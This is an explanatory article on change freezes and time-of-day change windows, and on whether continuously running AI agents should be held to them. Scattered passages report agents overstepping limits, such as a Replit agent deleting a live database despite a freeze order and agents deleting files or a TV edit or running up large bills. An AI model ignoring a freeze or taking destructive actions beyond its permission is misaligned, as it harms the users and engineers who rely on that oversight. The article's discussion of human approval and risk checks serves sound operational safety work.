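# Change freezes and time-of-day windows for continuously running AI agents

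## What change windows and freezes are, and what they assume about the people making changes

A change freeze is a period in which an organisation forbids changes to its computer systems, apart from stated exemptions. A change window is a recurring period, often a few hours a week, in which the organisation allows them. Banks, universities, online shops and government departments use such rules, which developed around human staff. The rules assume that a person makes the change and that other people are there to repair it if it fails. AI agents, which are AI models that work on a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and so on, now make the same sorts of change at any hour. Organisations therefore have to decide whether the rules should apply to agents too.

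*Implementing Technology Change* (2021), a review by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, defines a change as adding, modifying or removing anything that could affect an IT service. Examples include releasing a new version of a website, editing a firewall rule and deleting a table of customer records. The regulator studied more than a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019 and found that 1.6% led to an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality. Although that rate is low, firms manage changes carefully because they led to 24% of the incidents that firms rated as high severity.

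### The path of one change

Suppose a university wants to upgrade the database behind its student records. An engineer opens a change ticket, which is a formal proposal to alter the system. Some tickets need little discussion. The FCA glossary defines a "standard" change as a common, low-risk job that follows a fixed procedure and is approved in advance. A database upgrade is a "normal" change, so it goes through the whole process.

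The ticket goes to a change advisory board, a group that assesses, authorises and schedules changes. Under Aberystwyth University's *Change Freeze Policy v1.1*, the board makes sure that someone has assessed the impact, that testing is sufficient and that, where applicable, there is a plan for rolling back to the old version. In the FCA's sample, boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected no changes all year. The regulator suggested that many boards act more like flight control than quality assurance.

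The engineer then needs a time slot for the change. The University of Adelaide's *Change Management Process* provides two maintenance windows a week, at the times of least impact on users. Such windows can mean late nights for staff. The State of Oregon's *ONE downtime calendar* for December 2025 lists maintenance from 6pm on Saturday to 2am on Sunday, and one deployment window from 7:30pm on a Thursday to 12:30am on Friday. During the window, the engineer installs the upgrade, tests that the records system still works, watches for errors and either closes the ticket or rolls the change back.

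Software can now run much of this path automatically. On GOV.UK, the British government's website, a developer merges new code into the main copy, and software then builds it and installs it in a test environment. If a short set of automatic tests passes, the software moves the code to a second test environment and then to the live site, testing it again after each step. Under the site's guidance page, *Deployments*, developers should still deploy only between 9:30am and 5pm, and stop at 4pm on Fridays.

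### A freeze calendar and its exemptions

Auth0's *Change Freeze Policy* is a typical published calendar. Auth0 provides login systems for other companies' applications, so a fault at Auth0 can lock out the customers of many businesses at once.

| Freeze begins | Freeze ends | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2026 | 13 March 2026 | 5 days |
| 21 September 2026 | 25 September 2026 | 5 days |
| 25 November 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 8 days |
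| 23 December 2026 | 5 January 2027 | 14 days |

The published restrictions apply to Auth0's customers. During a freeze, they may not run load tests (sending heavy traffic to see how much a system can handle), penetration tests (simulated attacks) or failover tests (switching to a backup on purpose), or change their rate limits (caps on how many requests they can send). Customers must reschedule tests that were already approved, but approved rate-limit changes go ahead as planned. Customers can request exceptions, which Auth0 grants at its discretion. The November dates cover Thanksgiving and the Black Friday sales, and the December dates cover Christmas and New Year. Auth0 gives no particular reason for the weeks in March and September beyond the stability and resilience of its platform.

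An exemption is a class of change that may still go ahead during a freeze, or a single change that a named person has let through. Stanford University IT's *University IT Freeze Information* requires the requester to explain why the change cannot wait, what it alters and for whom, and how the event that the freeze protects would be affected if the change went wrong. The request then goes to the Associate Vice President for Enterprise Technology and to the business office. Security patches also wait unless they rank as high severity, and even those need an exception. The University of Portsmouth's *Change freeze timetable* is looser and exempts pre-approved, minimal-risk changes from its freezes. According to Orosz (2023), in *Code Freezes*, a director at Amazon can permit a deployment on a "Restricted" day, but a riskier "Blocked" day requires a vice-president's approval.

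Emergency changes must go in as soon as possible, for instance to end an outage, so they go through a faster version of the usual checks. Stanford University IT doesn't require an exception for a change that restores a service during a major incident. Firms in the FCA sample made over 33,000 emergency changes in 2019, between 3% and 5% of the total, though a few firms classed almost 20% of their changes as emergencies. The FCA saw a link between emergency changes and ageing infrastructure.

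### Three reasons for a rule about time

Organisations restrict the timing of changes because the person making the change may be tired or hurried, because the people who could repair a failure may be away, or because a failure would do more harm at that moment. Published notices often don't distinguish between these reasons, although they have different consequences for an agent.

The most familiar worry is fatigue. *The best decisions are never made at 2 AM…*, a post on the blog of Redgate, which sells database tools, recounts how an engineer and his team replaced large releases in the small hours with smaller ones during working hours, when colleagues were "available and alert". This is one team's story, so it illustrates the worry but doesn't measure it. Another worry is haste, which a freeze can itself cause. The Ministry of Justice's *Avoid code freezes*, guidance for the British ministry's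 own software teams, warns that people who see a freeze coming push out work they have not fully tested.

Change windows and freezes also take account of responders, the people on duty who can notice a failed change and repair it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, deploys its software every day except Friday. Its engineers say this is because the team that responds to incidents is small and they want those people to have their weekends. They will still deploy on a Friday to fix a serious problem such as a security hole, lost data or an outage.

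An outage does more harm at some points in the business calendar than at others, even when every engineer is at work and alert. Stanford University IT freezes its systems for the two weeks before the graduation ceremony. It freezes them again from 27 August to 18 September 2026, while finance staff close the year's accounts, and the freeze on the accounting software starts earlier, on 10 August. From 10 December it asks teams to reschedule risky changes so that they don't disrupt donors who want to give before the tax year ends.

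Many rules combine two of these reasons. *End-of-Year Change Freeze Notice*, from the security software company Axiad, cites reduced staffing and customers' greater sensitivity to disruption. Toast's *Deployment best practices*, written for developers who connect their software to its restaurant platform, rules out deploying from Friday to Sunday because restaurants are busier and fewer of Toast's support staff are available. Cipriani (2024), an engineering manager at Wikimedia, told its developers that deployments stop every year for the late-December holidays and for the busy fundraising season.

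These reasons can also conflict. Microsoft (2013) described scheduling upgrades of an online service during normal working hours, when use was heaviest, so that the right developers would be available and nobody would be worn out by late nights. This caused little concern while upgrades went smoothly, but Microsoft had to reconsider the schedule once they became less reliable. A window like Oregon's spares users but has engineers working at one in the morning. British government guidance, *Deploying software regularly*, lists such unsociable hours among the drawbacks of release windows.

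### What the rules take for granted

The stated reasons rest on assumptions that nobody needed to write down while people wrote every change. The most obvious is that changes arrive at human pace. *Releasing applications to GOV.UK* (2014) describes how a team booked a slot of about thirty minutes in a shared calendar, read any notes about the application, and collected a token called the Badger of Deploy from the second-line support team, a process that limited how many releases could fit into a working day. *How and why we switched to continuous deployment on GOV.UK* (2021) reports that some years later the average change still waited three days between writing and deployment. At that rate, a one-week freeze leaves a backlog that people can sort through afterwards.

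Human review still slows changes to some extent. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) estimated the effects of AI coding tools using records from 718 firms that adopted them at different dates. Agents raised coding productivity, but code review held back part of the gain because reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent more of the code back for revision. Review doesn't slow changes that skip it, however. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the software blogger paddo (2026) cites telemetry from the analytics company Faros AI, covering 22,000 developers, in which changes merged without review rose by 31.3%.

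The rules also assume that the person making a change reads the notice. When GOV.UK declares a freeze, a setting stops automatic deployments, but developers can still deploy by hand. To deter them, *Deployments* recommends a visible label in the release tool, a message to everyone in the developers' chat channel and an email. Stanford announces its year-end gift freeze at a meeting, with no formal restriction behind it. An agent doesn't attend meetings, and it sees a chat channel only if someone has connected it to one. An agent that does receive the instruction may still disobey it. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database despite an order to freeze changes.

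Lastly, the rules assume that work stops when staff go home. Orosz reports that GitHub, the code-hosting company, let each team decide on year-end freezes. One of its engineers said there was effectively a freeze anyway, mainly because hardly anyone was around. That kind of freeze takes no effort to run, but it no longer holds if something keeps working over the holiday.

### What an agent is, and how it comes to work at night

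An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is the AI itself, which takes in text and returns text. The harness is ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, such as a command line, a database connection or an email account. The model cannot operate a tool itself, so it returns a request to use one, which the harness carries out. The harness then adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model, which returns its next request. This loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops it.

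Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a booking page loads slowly. The model requests the server's logs, then the list of recent database queries, and identifies a slow one. It then requests a new index, a structure that speeds up searches. The first two requests only read information and the third would change a live database, but the model writes all three in the same form. What happens next depends on the harness and the permissions of the tool's account. The harness and the tools can run in different places. Vercel (2026), a company that hosts websites and applications, describes a setup in which the AI company Anthropic runs the loop while each command runs in an isolated environment that the customer owns.

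Everything the model takes into account has to fit in its context window, which holds a limited amount of text. The harness starts the window with the system prompt (the operator's instructions), then adds the task, the model's own requests and the tool results. A long job can fill the window, and many harnesses then apply compaction, which replaces the older parts of the session with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. The system prompt normally stays because the harness sends it again with each call. But a freeze notice that arrived as a chat message in the first hour can be lost, because in the sixth hour it reaches the model only if the summary includes it.

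Agents end up working at night for ordinary reasons. An engineer may hand over a long task at five in the afternoon and leave, and the agent reaches the step that alters the live system at two in the morning. A scheduler may start the agent at a fixed hour, perhaps to install updates while few people are using the service. An event can also start it. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a set-up in which a small program automatically calls an agent to plan the upgrade of a group of servers. The agent inspects the servers and reports whether the upgrade is ready, blocked or in need of repairs first. AWS cautions that the program does not check the details it passes on, so a faulty message can leave the agent investigating placeholder data.

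In June 2026 Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of the deployments on its platform, up from less than 3% six months earlier. The total was about six million deployments a day, but paddo points out that this includes previews, temporary copies of a site that let people look at a change before release, and agents produce many of them. It is therefore unclear how many of the changes agents start reach the public. Agents' share has also grown earlier in the process, on GitHub. They wrote the first draft of 17% of pull requests (proposals to merge new code) in March 2026 and of more than 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

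### Which reasons still apply

Using agents clearly removes fatigue as a reason for change windows and freezes. A model does not get tired at 2am, although a long session can leave it with a less complete record of what happened earlier. Using agents only partly removes haste, because a manager who wants a feature live before a freeze can assign ten agents to it that afternoon.

The problem of absent responders remains, and agents can make it worse. An agent may deploy at two in the morning when nobody who understands the change is awake, whereas an engineer deploying at that hour was at least there to respond. Agents can take over some of the repair work. Vercel's agent, launched in June, investigates alerts, links an incident to the deployment that caused it and recommends a fix. By default, however, it has read-only access, and a person must approve the fix. Wikimedia's reason for quiet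 Fridays therefore also applies to agents' changes, as long as the people who must approve repairs are away for the weekend.

The harm from a badly timed failure does not depend on who made the change. If a change takes down Stanford's accounting system in the second week of September, the accounts close late whether an engineer or an agent made it.

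## The case for holding agents to the same windows and freezes as staff

The strongest reason to hold agents to the staff calendar is that the people who repair failed changes sleep at night and take holidays in December. Amazon applied this reasoning to automated release pipelines that involve no AI, which its teams can limit to certain hours. The Amazon Builders' Library's *Going faster with continuous delivery* says that teams at AWS generally choose business hours, so that plenty of people are available if a deployment causes trouble. A pipeline, like an agent, doesn't get tired, so fatigue can't be the reason for the rule. Acquia's *Can I schedule a deploy outside of standard business hours?* (2025) similarly tells the web-hosting company's customers that they may deploy at any hour, but that its staff can help with complications during the working day.

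### The expected cost of a change

A short formula captures the argument. The expected loss from a change is the average cost of its failures if an organisation made the same kind of change many times:

expected loss = chance of failure × hours until repaired × cost per hour

Suppose 2% of a company's changes fail, slightly above the 1.6% that led to incidents in the FCA's sample of financial firms. Each failure costs $10,000 an hour until somebody repairs it. By day the repair takes half an hour, so the average cost per change is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $100. At night a failure lasts eight hours because nobody finds it sooner, which raises the average to $1,600. Forty changes therefore have an expected cost of $64,000 at night, compared with $4,000 by day.

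The agent's failure rate at night would have to fall sixteenfold, to 0.125%, for its night changes to cost the same as the engineers' daytime changes. Showing that an agent makes fewer mistakes than the engineers is therefore not enough. An agent that failed half as often would still cost $800 a change at night, eight times what the engineers' changes cost by day.

There is little sign that agents have improved failure rates by nearly that much. paddo cites a June 2026 survey of 200 engineering leaders by the monitoring company New Relic, in which 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review, but 78% reported more incidents traceable to it. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) also describes more outages and quality problems as engineers use agents daily. But neither source gives a failure rate per change, so the increase in incidents could simply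 be due to more code.

The other two terms can also be disputed. Eight hours is close to the worst case. If the agent spread its changes evenly through the night, failures would wait about four hours on average, and its failure rate would only have to fall eightfold. An outage at night also tends to affect fewer customers, which is why some Amazon teams outside AWS prefer to deploy when traffic is low. If a failure cost the invented company only $2,500 an hour at night, an eight-hour wait would still make each change four times as expensive as by day. Night and day changes would cost the same at $625 an hour. An outage in an accounting system that nobody opens before nine might well cost less than that.

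Waiting also delays the benefits of a change. In the original example, holding a change until morning saves $1,500 on average, so it should go ahead at night if having it in place overnight is worth more than that. Exemptions for urgent fixes exist for such cases.

### Mistakes that multiply before morning

The example treats the forty changes as separate, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may repeat the same error in all of them. Suppose it makes five changes an hour. During the day, someone who notices the problem and stops the agent within half an hour has two or three changes to undo. If nobody looks until morning, there are forty to undo, and the later ones may build on the earlier ones. In *AI in SRE*, a white paper on how Google uses AI to keep its services running, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues warn that an agent's failures can spread much further and faster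 than a human operator's.

Some recent cases fit this argument better than others. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, was out at dinner when he caught an agent wasting $1,000 in AI usage charges over a weekend. On a weekday, a colleague might have noticed sooner. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An accounting agent at a financial firm found a corrupted value in a ledger and kept trying to correct it. In less than an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls to other software, which cost about $50,000, and disrupted live transactions. At that speed, restricting the agent to office hours alone might not have saved much of the money.

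An agent can make a mistake too quickly for even a person who is watching to do much about it. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted a developer's files at that rate. Restricting agents to working hours helps most with mistakes that unfold over several hours, while faster ones call for a limit that stops the agent automatically.

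### Questions that nobody answers

An agent often needs something from a person partway through a task, such as a missing fact or permission for a risky step. Unless it has information about who is available, an agent acts as if "every approver is at their desk", in the words of tianpan.co's *The Agent That Scheduled Itself Into the Maintenance Window* (2026). At Google, the software that carries out agents' repairs can classify an action as too risky to run automatically and send an engineer an approval request instead. Getting that approval takes a few minutes at three in the afternoon, but at three in the morning somebody has to wake up or the work has to wait.

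*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem mathematically. Several agents, each with its own task, rely on one person to answer questions, and that person is available only some of the time. While a question is pending, the agent can carry on with steps that don't depend on the answer, or search existing records and withdraw the question if it finds the answer there. But no task is complete until the agent has the missing information, so an agent that has finished its other steps at night and found nothing in the records has to wait until morning.

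A real agent may guess instead, and sometimes the harness determines what happens to an unanswered request. Some approval systems reject a request that nobody has answered within a few minutes, which is safe but ends the night's work. The *HITL Timeout Example* in the documentation for Agno, a toolkit for building agents, shows that a developer can instead have requests approved automatically once the time limit has passed. With that setting, the approval step gives people control only while they are awake to respond.

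Waking an engineer gets an answer but brings fatigue back into the process. In DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026), Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, describes an agent that investigates a failing system while the engineer sleeps, writes a fix and pages the engineer to review it. The 22 engineers on the team behind this arrangement ship half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. An engineer paged at 3am is therefore tired and probably unfamiliar with the code.

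The problem would ease if agents asked for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long task, and recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. Agents could then take most routine steps at night without approval, but the riskiest would still need someone awake to approve them.

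### A rule anyone can check, and a rest for staff

A freeze defined by dates is easy to apply. Anyone can see whether 27 December falls within it, and an auditor can see afterwards whether a change broke it. Google's risk check on each action that an agent proposes, by contrast, is based on deployments in progress, active incidents, how much more unreliability the service can tolerate and the time of day. Such a check can rate redirecting traffic away from a group of servers as safe on a quiet night and dangerous at a regional peak, but somebody has to build it and supply it with live data.

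One rule for everybody also closes a loophole, because an engineer who missed the deadline could otherwise hand the change to an agent. Google has adopted the general principle. *AI in SRE*, a shorter article by Malesevic and Heiser on the same programme, requires new AI systems to comply with existing policies and agents to meet the same safety requirements as people. It doesn't discuss freezes, but a company could apply the principle directly to its freeze policy.

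Freezes also let people rest, which is a benefit however often changes fail. OneSignal, which delivers notifications for apps and websites, described its experience in a post in late December 2020. It had frozen its systems from 30 October to 8 November, around the American election. The day before the freeze, its developers rushed out billing code that caused trouble for a large customer, and the company held back the fix for several days. The service stayed up throughout, but the engineers doubted that they had needed the freeze. Managers still chose a looser freeze for Christmas, which held back new features but allowed any release that made life easier for the operations staff. The post concluded that people should be resting then, "no matter how good" the deployment pipeline is.

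Orosz likewise reports that freezes let people on holiday disconnect, confident that no troublesome change is going live. If agents are exempt, people lose that confidence. This mainly affects on-call engineers and frontline support staff, who, as PagerDuty points out, don't fully get the time off anyway. SQLServerCentral's *The Code Freeze*, commenting on survey data that Orosz collected, notes that freezes help staff take a break, but that some people keep working and cause problems when they merge their changes afterwards.

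### Automatic repair and round-the-clock staff

The expected-loss argument fails where repair takes no longer at night than by day. Amazon's pipelines release new code to a small group of customers first and restore the old version if errors rise. A pipeline might wait for 3,000 good results, with no bad ones, before continuing. Graphite, which makes code-review tools, quotes AWS engineer Clare Liguori as saying in 2021 that when a deployment causes a problem, the pipeline is usually rolling it back before the on-call engineer has logged in.

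Automatic repair covers only the faults that software detects. Suppose the invented company's software reverses 90% of failures within six minutes and leaves the rest to people. The average loss falls to $28 a change by day and $178 at night. Night is still about six times as expensive, but the difference has shrunk from $1,500 to $150, and many changes would be worth that. However, Charity Majors, co-founder of the monitoring company Honeycomb and a well-known critic of freezes, concedes on her blog, charity.wtf, that freezes are probably sensible for teams that can't generally find problems in new code before their customers do. She adds that most teams lack the monitoring tools this requires.

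Having staff in several time zones also weakens the case, since 3am in Seattle is late morning in Dublin. AWS told NIST, the American standards agency, that software engineers monitor its cloud services around the clock, all year. Yet AWS teams, which have this cover and automatic rollback, still generally deploy in business hours. One engineer on duty may be enough to notice a fault, but a difficult repair can need several colleagues who know the system. Time zones also help less at Christmas, when offices in many countries close at the same time.

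Some agents do more of the repair work than Vercel's, which by default only investigates and recommends a fix. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that go from an alert to a pull request without routine human help. Google's AI Operator, which responds first to alerts, repairs minor incidents by itself, but an engineer must approve its critical operations. Agents therefore shorten the wait for repairs to small faults, but repairs to serious ones still depend on someone being awake.

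### Changes with no way back

Supporters of time rules reply that rolling back software doesn't undo everything the software did. Xu (2022), in *Are Code Freezes Still Necessary?*, interviewed Chris Miller, an engineer at the mattress company Saatva. The company can test a website change on 5% of visitors. But its ordering system charges customers and tells a factory to make their mattresses, and Miller sees no practical way to release a change to that system for only some customers. He keeps freezes for such systems and uses sales data to narrow them almost to the hour.

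Deleted data can be harder still to recover. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the reported loss of months of work on a finished season. Ordinary rollbacks also become riskier as agents speed up development. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that when dozens of changes follow one another quickly, returning to the last version known to work may remove security fixes made since.

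If no copy of the data exists, an engineer at work can't restore it either. But during the day, someone can examine the change beforehand and stop the agent before it repeats the mistake. Irreversible changes are therefore a better argument for requiring human approval during working hours than for banning all activity at night.

tianpan.co (2026) proposes a rule along these lines in an essay on agents and business hours. It tells of a support agent at an unnamed software company that correctly refunded a duplicate charge and emailed the customer at 3:14am. The customer took the refund for a sign of fraud and opened a case with the bank before anyone at the company was awake to explain. Under the proposed rule, agents may read, analyse and draft all night, but anything that would notify or interrupt a person waits for a suitable hour unless it is critical. A company could divide changes to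 live systems in the same way. Its agent would write and test the forty changes overnight, and deploy them after nine, when someone is there to stop it.

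## The case against calendar rules, and what would replace them

Holding a finished change until nine the next morning does little harm, but a Christmas freeze can hold it for two weeks. Some critics of such freezes would abolish them and release small, constantly tested changes all year. Others would keep restrictions but base them on conditions, such as whether a responder is on duty, instead of the date. Both groups complain that systems still fail during a freeze and that the changes it holds back cause trouble once it ends.

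### Failures during a freeze

FireHydrant's *Avoid frostbite* recounts a holiday freeze during which a web application stalled and every request timed out. The application had a bug in how it queried its database for records between two dates. Each such query left a little data in the database's memory until the connection closed. Normally the next deployment closed the connections, so nobody had noticed the leak. Without deployments, the data built up until the memory ran out. The engineers took hours to find the cause because they didn't think to suspect a lack of deployments.

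FireHydrant sells incident-management software. A scheduled restart would also have cleared the memory without lifting the freeze. Still, a system that agents update dozens of times a day may never have run for a week without a restart, so a freeze puts it in a state nobody has tested.

QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the abstract and speaker interview for a November talk by Prachi Jain and Sandhya Narayan of Netflix, argues more broadly that freezes delay bug fixes and security patches. A freeze appears safe only until it ends and the accumulated changes reach the live system together. The speakers think a freeze may have been reasonable for a company with a handful of services but is an imprecise and expensive tool for one with thousands.

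The Ministry of Justice worries more about what happens when something breaks during a freeze. The team may need to make a change to fix it, and must then use an exceptions process it rarely practises, often outside office hours. The person who must approve the change may be unreachable. Outside suppliers also make some changes during a freeze, because they serve many customers and often can't stop work for one of them.

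The ministry still accepts a freeze if it meets six conditions:

- It covers one system, or a small cluster that a single group maintains.
- It lasts a few days at most, preferably outside working hours.
- Nobody plans other work on the system in that time.
- The team has little confidence that it can change the system predictably, and gaining that confidence would take much more effort than the freeze is worth.
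- The team has scheduled work to make future freezes less necessary.
- Everyone affected understands how to request an exception.

A two-week Christmas freeze would fail because it is too long. A shorter freeze would also fail if agents kept writing changes for the frozen system, because the ministry expects other work on that system to stop.

### Six hundred changes in the queue

An invented company illustrates what happens when agents keep working. It normally releases sixty changes a day, most of them written by agents, and its reviewers and pipeline can handle at most 100. It declares a ten-day freeze over Christmas, but the agents carry on, so 600 changes are waiting when the freeze ends. The time needed to clear them is:

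days to clear = changes waiting ÷ (daily release capacity − new changes per day)

The company releases 100 changes a day while 60 new ones arrive, so the queue shrinks by 40 a day and clears in 15 days. Until then, its release rate is two-thirds above normal.

If people had been writing the changes, many of them would have been on holiday too. If they had written only twenty a day during the freeze, 200 changes would be waiting, and the company would clear them in five days.

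The time needed to clear the queue depends heavily on how close the company already is to its limit. If its agents wrote 80 changes a day, during the freeze and afterwards, 800 would be waiting when the freeze ended and the queue would take 40 days to clear. At 90 a day it would take 90 days, and at 100 or more it would never clear.

Spotify's figures for 2026 suggest how quickly a company can approach that limit. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports that pull request frequency rose by 76%, with the vast majority written by a developer and an agent together. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the number of changes merged each month more than doubled. A 76% increase would take the invented company from 60 changes a day to about 106, more than it could release even without a freeze.

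In practice a company would have to raise its capacity as well. Spotify automatically merges changes it considers safe and concentrates human review where it matters most. Over several years its maintenance system has merged more than 2.5 million automated changes, the vast majority without human involvement. If the invented company's capacity also rose by 76%, the queue would again clear in 15 days but would start with 1,056 changes instead of 600.

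Larger projects can join the queue too. At Spotify, moving backend services to newer technology once occupied hundreds of teams for weeks or months. One engineer can now do it with agents in a few days, so several such migrations could finish during a single freeze. Changes are also accumulating faster elsewhere. Smith (2026) reports in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits, or saved sets of edits, in September, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

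A long queue is not necessarily dangerous. If 2% of changes fail, about twelve of the 600 will fail whether they go out during the freeze or after it, and after it the engineers are back at work to repair them. The backlog argument therefore holds only if queued changes are more likely to fail, or harder to repair, than if they had gone out on the day they were finished.

This is plausible. The Ministry of Justice warns that changes released in quick succession may interact in ways that nobody fully understands, which also makes faults harder to repair. FireHydrant asks how a team would undo a change from three merges ago, when later changes may depend on it. By the time a change reaches users, their needs may also be different. An agent can rewrite an outdated change with little effort, but somebody then has to check it again. How much the failure rate rises in practice depends partly on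 release size, which the FCA collected data on.

### Small changes all year round

Those who would abolish freezes argue that changes should never have to queue. Honeycomb shows how this can work with AI-written code by running an hourly "deploy train" that releases whatever changes are ready. On a typical workday, it makes twelve to fourteen deployments containing about seventy pull requests, and reverses between one and three of them. It recovers from a bad change within the hour because the next train leaves soon after. Each deployment reaches every customer at once, so frequent trains limit how long a fault lasts but not how many people it affects. Feature flags can limit that too, by letting the company turn off one change without removing the others.

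Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that merges on its busiest weekdays rose from about 30 to 74 as AI came to write more than four-fifths of new code. Incidents rose roughly in line with the number of changes, so small releases didn't make each change safer. The company says it aims to make each failure easy to contain. This reduces expected loss by shortening the time until repair, while the chance of failure stays about the same.

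The credit-card company Imprint reports a better result in *Speeding up code review with `small-change`* (2026). It says its average engineer merges four times as many pull requests as two years earlier, while incidents fell by 42% and critical incidents by 78% from one half-year to the next. The two comparisons cover different periods, so they don't give a failure rate per change, but they show that a company can merge far more code and have fewer incidents.

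Imprint's practice also suggests a compromise. *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026) describes one person there merging 170 pull requests in seven days, mostly written by agents on the company's servers. About 150 went straight to the live system, but not all of them were switched on for users. A company could keep deploying this way during a freeze and wait until it ends to switch the new features on. It would still have a queue in January, but it could switch the features on one at a time and switch any of them off again separately. This wouldn't help with changes that take effect as soon as they are installed, such as a new database structure.

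Honeycomb adds a reason specific to agents, which is that they need to find out whether their code worked in production, and a change that ships six weeks later "effectively doesn't exist" for that purpose. During a freeze, agents can therefore build one change on top of another without learning that the first was wrong.

The record of frequent releases is less useful for judging how releases go at night, because Honeycomb's twelve to fourteen hourly release trains cover only about half the day, presumably the half when most of its engineers are awake.

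### Conditions instead of dates

Netflix's alternative is to estimate the risk of each deployment. *Beyond Blanket Freezes* (Jain and Narayan, 2026), an earlier talk on the same work, proposes classifying services by risk and building the result into the release pipeline. The later version lists the factors the pipeline uses: how critical the service is, how much else would fail with it, how well tests cover it and how confident the system is in the deployment. Teams can bypass a restriction, but the system records the bypass. Riskier releases can go out region by region. Jain and Narayan advise other companies to start with an informal map of which services matter most, which would already show where a general freeze does more harm than good.

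Meta has published the most detailed results for this approach. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu et al., 2025) describes how the company once blocked all changes during sensitive periods. Engineers objected that this delayed even internal tools that users never see. Meta then asked experts to list the riskiest parts of the code, and later replaced their lists with a statistical model that estimates each change's chance of causing an outage. The strongest warning signs were that a change touched a file involved in an earlier outage, touched core services, or involved a lot of code. The system holds changes above a chosen risk level unless an engineer gives a reason to proceed.

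On past data, the experts' lists would have held 27.3% of all changes and 38% of those that caused outages. The model, set to hold the same share of changes, would have caught 60.8% of those that caused outages. In the winter freeze of 2023, Meta held only 16% of changes, and more than a third of those went ahead after an engineer gave a reason. The company accepted 42% more changes than in the previous winter and had 52% fewer outages, so outages per change fell by about two-thirds. There was no control group, and other improvements could account for part of the fall, but the result is good evidence that a company can let most changes through a freeze without having more outages.

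Meta (2025) reported accepting more than 10,000 changes during one major event in 2024, with minimal effect on its services. The calendar still matters in this system because Meta chooses how much risk to accept for each sensitive period, and the model filters changes accordingly.

A company could write a simpler rule for its agents. In the invented example below, software checks the situations from top to bottom and follows the instruction for the first one that applies.

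| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| The change cannot affect a live service or its data | Go ahead at any hour |
| Nobody could undo the change within ten minutes | Wait for a named person to approve it |
| The service has an open incident or an unusual number of errors | Wait, unless a responder has chosen this change as the repair |
| No responder could start work within ten minutes | Wait until one is on duty |
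| None of these applies | Go ahead, and undo the change if errors rise |

### Three agent actions on 25 December

Suppose that on Christmas Day the invented company's agents want to fix a typo in an internal guide, lengthen the website's payment timeout, and delete a database of old orders that has no backup.

| Agent's action | Freeze by date | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the guide | Blocked, unless exempt | Goes ahead |
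| Lengthen the payment wait | Blocked | Goes ahead if the website is healthy and a responder is on duty |
| Delete the database | Blocked | Waits for a named person |

The calendar freeze and the conditional rule differ less than their supporters might suggest. A sensible freeze would exempt the spelling correction, and neither rule lets the agent delete the database on its own. But the conditional rule also protects the database in March, when no freeze is in force.

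The disagreement is over the payment setting. The conditional rule lets it go live at 2 p.m., when the on-call engineer is at a laptop. At 3 a.m. the engineer might be asleep with a pager nearby, and the company must have decided beforehand whether that counts as being on duty. A company should also know how well it can judge the risk of configuration changes. Meta describes its risk scoring for these changes as less mature than its scoring for code, although they cause a large share of its outages.

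Even the spelling correction needs a limit. If other agents follow the guide when they operate the website, editing a command in the guide could affect a live service, so the software would have to treat that edit as a configuration change.

### Who recommends such rules for agents

NHI Management Group's *What breaks when an AI agent can still write to production* recommends treating agents' access to live systems as "policy decisions, not calendar decisions". Software would judge each request when the agent makes it, based on the type of task, a risk score and whether the action creates, modifies or deletes something. It would also consider the change window, and the group still wants companies to block agents from writing to live systems during a freeze. The group publishes research on the accounts and credentials that software uses to log in, and the article promotes that research but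 doesn't advertise a product that applies the rule.

Junction Panel has a more direct commercial interest, since it sells software for supervising coding agents. Its *How to Run AI Coding Agents During a Release Freeze* sets different rules for different types of work. Agents may repair a fault that blocks the release once someone has reviewed the fix, and they may usually repair tests. Large refactors and dependency upgrades usually wait, while database migrations need explicit approval. A person must review any change to deployment settings.

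Google also applies conditions of this kind, through the risk check on its own agents' actions, and has no need to sell the check.

### When the conditions are wrong

Supporters of freezes reply that software can misjudge whether a condition is met, while checking the date requires no judgment. On past data, Meta's model would have missed about 39% of the changes that caused outages. Amazon's video service has a more accurate model, which it wants to use in place of general freezes around live sports. Kurup, Suh and colleagues, in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested it on 2,980 changes, 149 of which had caused incidents. It identified 79% of the harmful changes, missing about 32, and about 93% of its warnings were correct. Amazon intends the model to flag changes for people to review, not to make the final decision.

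Kurup and colleagues also asked a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the same changes directly. It found almost as many of the harmful ones, but only 16% of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better, but until someone has tested them, an agent's judgment that its own change is safe is a poor basis for releasing it.

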